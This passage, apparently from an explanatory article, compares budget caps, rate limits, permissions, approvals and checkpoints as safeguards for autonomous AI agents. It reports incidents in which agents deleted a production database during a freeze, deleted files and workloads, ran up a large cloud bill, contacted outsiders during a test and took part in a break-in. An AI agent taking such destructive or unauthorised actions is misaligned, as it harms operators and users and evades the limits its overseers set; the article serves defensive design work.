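A narrower count is more likely to catch them. It can cover all the agents' requests to one outside organisation, much as IRLbot's limit covers each physical server. If 700 agents send ten requests each to one company, the count reaches 7,000, even though no single agent has done anything unusual. An alert at a few hundred requests might have drawn attention to the agents in July.

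A limit on requests protects a server from overload better than from intrusion, because a break-in may need only a few successful requests. Agents that are supposed to work alone don't need to message one another, so a more suitable safeguard is to block the channels between them, block their access to outside systems, and investigate the first message that gets through. An operator should also count work against the project's budget instead of the agent's, so that a replacement agent gets only what is left.

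### When the cutoff does the harm

Stopping an agent does not reverse what it has done. AISI ended all its test runs and isolated the relevant machines within about an hour of the first alert. The agents' material was still online, and AISI had to work with the code-sharing platform GitHub to remove it and notify the users the agents had contacted.

An agent can also leave paid services running after its budget stops it. A cloud server normally incurs charges until someone shuts it down, so if a cap had stopped the DN42 agent after it started its servers, the charges would presumably have continued. At a hypothetical $10 an hour, servers left running from Friday evening to Monday morning could add $600 to the bill.

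Half-finished changes are another danger. Suppose an agent is moving 1,000 customer records to a new database and deletes each old record after copying it. If a cap stops the agent after 600, neither database holds a complete list. A shop that uses only the new one will appear to have lost 400 customers. The agent can avoid this by copying and checking all 1,000 records before deleting any old ones. A cutoff during the copying then leaves the old database intact.

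Many databases also support transactions, which make a group of changes take effect together or not at all. If the agent stops partway through, the database discards the unfinished group. Transactions work well within a single database but can't recall an email or a payment.

For longer jobs, the operator can save a checkpoint before the agent starts and at regular intervals while it runs. The checkpoints have to be frequent because going back to one also removes other people's work. Replit warns, in documentation quoted by The Stack, that a rollback discards all later changes, including the user's own edits. With hourly checkpoints, people lose at most about an hour of work.

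The agent also needs part of its budget to clean up. The same reservation rule that prevents overspending can provide for this. Before each action, the program checks that

used so far + next action + clean-up needed after that action ≤ cap.

Suppose an agent is capped at 50 calls, and it takes one call to start a server and one to delete it. If the agent starts more than 25 servers, it won't have enough calls left to delete them all.

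| Clean-up reserve | Servers the agent can start | Servers it can delete | Servers left running |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| A flat 10% of the cap | 45 | 5 | 40 |
| One call for each server | 25 | 25 | 0 |

Chen and colleagues set aside a fixed 10% for recovery, which would be far too little here. The right amount depends on what the agent has started, and the program has to update it after every action.

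If a cap stopped the agent because it was misbehaving, the operator may not want the same agent to clean up. A separate program can use the reserved calls to do this, working from the cloud provider's list of what the agent created. The operator can also give each server an expiry time, such as two hours, that a monitoring program has to keep renewing. The server then shuts down even if both the agent and the clean-up program fail.

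Automatic cleaning is also risky. The agent that deleted about 200 workloads at Anthropic was doing a clean-up. After a suspected attack, deletion can also destroy evidence, so an operator may do better to disconnect the machines and keep them for investigators, as AISI did.

### Caps, permissions and approvals

A permission determines in advance whether an agent may take a kind of action. An approval requires a person to review one proposed action. A cap lets an agent take up to a set number of actions without anyone judging each one. The table below compares the three in the incidents above. Everything in its second column is inferred.

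| Incident | What a plausible cap would have done | Safeguard that fits better |
|---|---|---|
| Replit database | Missed the deletion unless the cap was zero | Read-only access during the freeze, and checkpoints |
| 48,000 files | Prevented nearly all the deletions if it counted files | A cap on files, with deletion permitted only in the project's own folder |
| DN42 bill | Missed it with a token cap, reduced it with an up-to-date cap on server charges | Permission for small servers only, plus a cap on their number |
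| AISI test | Shortened the attempt with a time cap | No posting to outsiders without approval |
| Hugging Face break-in | Missed it with a cap on each agent, perhaps reduced it with a shared one | Isolation of the agents and no access to outside systems |

Permissions look best in most of these cases, but partly because we know in hindsight which action was harmful. Before the AISI test, internet access looked like something the agents needed. Removing every permission an agent might misuse will often leave it unable to do its job. Permissions are also poor at preventing harm from actions that are harmful only when repeated many times. An agent that is allowed to delete one temporary file is usually also able to delete 48,000 files with the same permission.

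Approvals let a person consider the circumstances if the request contains enough information. Spiro writes that the DN42 operator apparently approved a prompt that contained only a request to continue, and argues that a prompt stating the price of the servers would have stopped the agent immediately. That is plausible but untested, and Spiro's company, Cosmic, sells agent software with an approval feature. Spiro's example price of $800 an hour is also about three times the hourly average of the reported bill over a day. This discrepancy shows why a program should calculate the figure from the provider's prices, since a request written by the agent may repeat the agent's mistake.

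Approvals also use up a person's attention. In the records that Waghmare and Sufi studied, their system would have sent about 1.6 approval requests per run. At that rate, 1,200 runs would produce 1,920 requests, and a person who spent one minute on each would need 32 hours. Long before the end, most reviewers would start approving requests without reading them.

A cap needs no attention until the agent reaches it. It can also restrict misuse that nobody foresaw, if the misuse uses what the cap counts. Caps therefore suit routine, reversible actions, such as editing files that have saved copies. Approvals are more useful for serious actions that happen only a few times a day, and the operator can remove permission for anything the task does not require.

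### Buying time and limiting the worst case

Supporters of caps can reply that these incidents set too high a standard. Permissions and reviewers fail too, and when they do, a cap limits the loss and gives people time to respond. The reply is sound under conditions that an operator can check. If one action does at most h of harm, each agent may take n actions and there are N agents, the total harm is at most

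N × n × h.

How well the limit on the worst case protects an operator depends on these three numbers. With ordinary files, h is usually small, so a cap of 20 deletions limits the loss to something most operators could accept. With ten servers at $5 a month, the operator can calculate the largest charge in advance. But if one of the permitted actions can erase the company's only customer database, h is the value of the whole database, and even a cap of one action (n = 1) allows that loss. If agents can start more agents with fresh budgets, N has no limit.

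The argument about time depends on how soon somebody notices. With a bucket of 20 deletions that refills at ten an hour, an agent can delete 30 files if a person steps in after an hour, but 740 if nobody does for three days. AISI contained its incident about an hour after an alert arrived on 28 July, but the behaviour had begun on 25 July. A slower agent would have given AISI more time only if someone had been watching for that behaviour.

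The DN42 operator noticed after about a day. A limit of $10 an hour would have reduced the bill from $6,531.30 to about $240, assuming the counter added each server's price when the agent started it instead of waiting for AWS's billing data. The reply is strongest in this case because the charges accumulated steadily, the operator eventually looked, and money is easy to count.

A delay can give people time to respond to a single destructive action, which a rate limit can't. If a database provider keeps deleted data for seven days before erasing it, the customer has that long to notice a mistaken deletion that took nine seconds. Messages can also wait in an outbox until a person has had a chance to look at them, but the delay no longer helps once a stranger has opened one.
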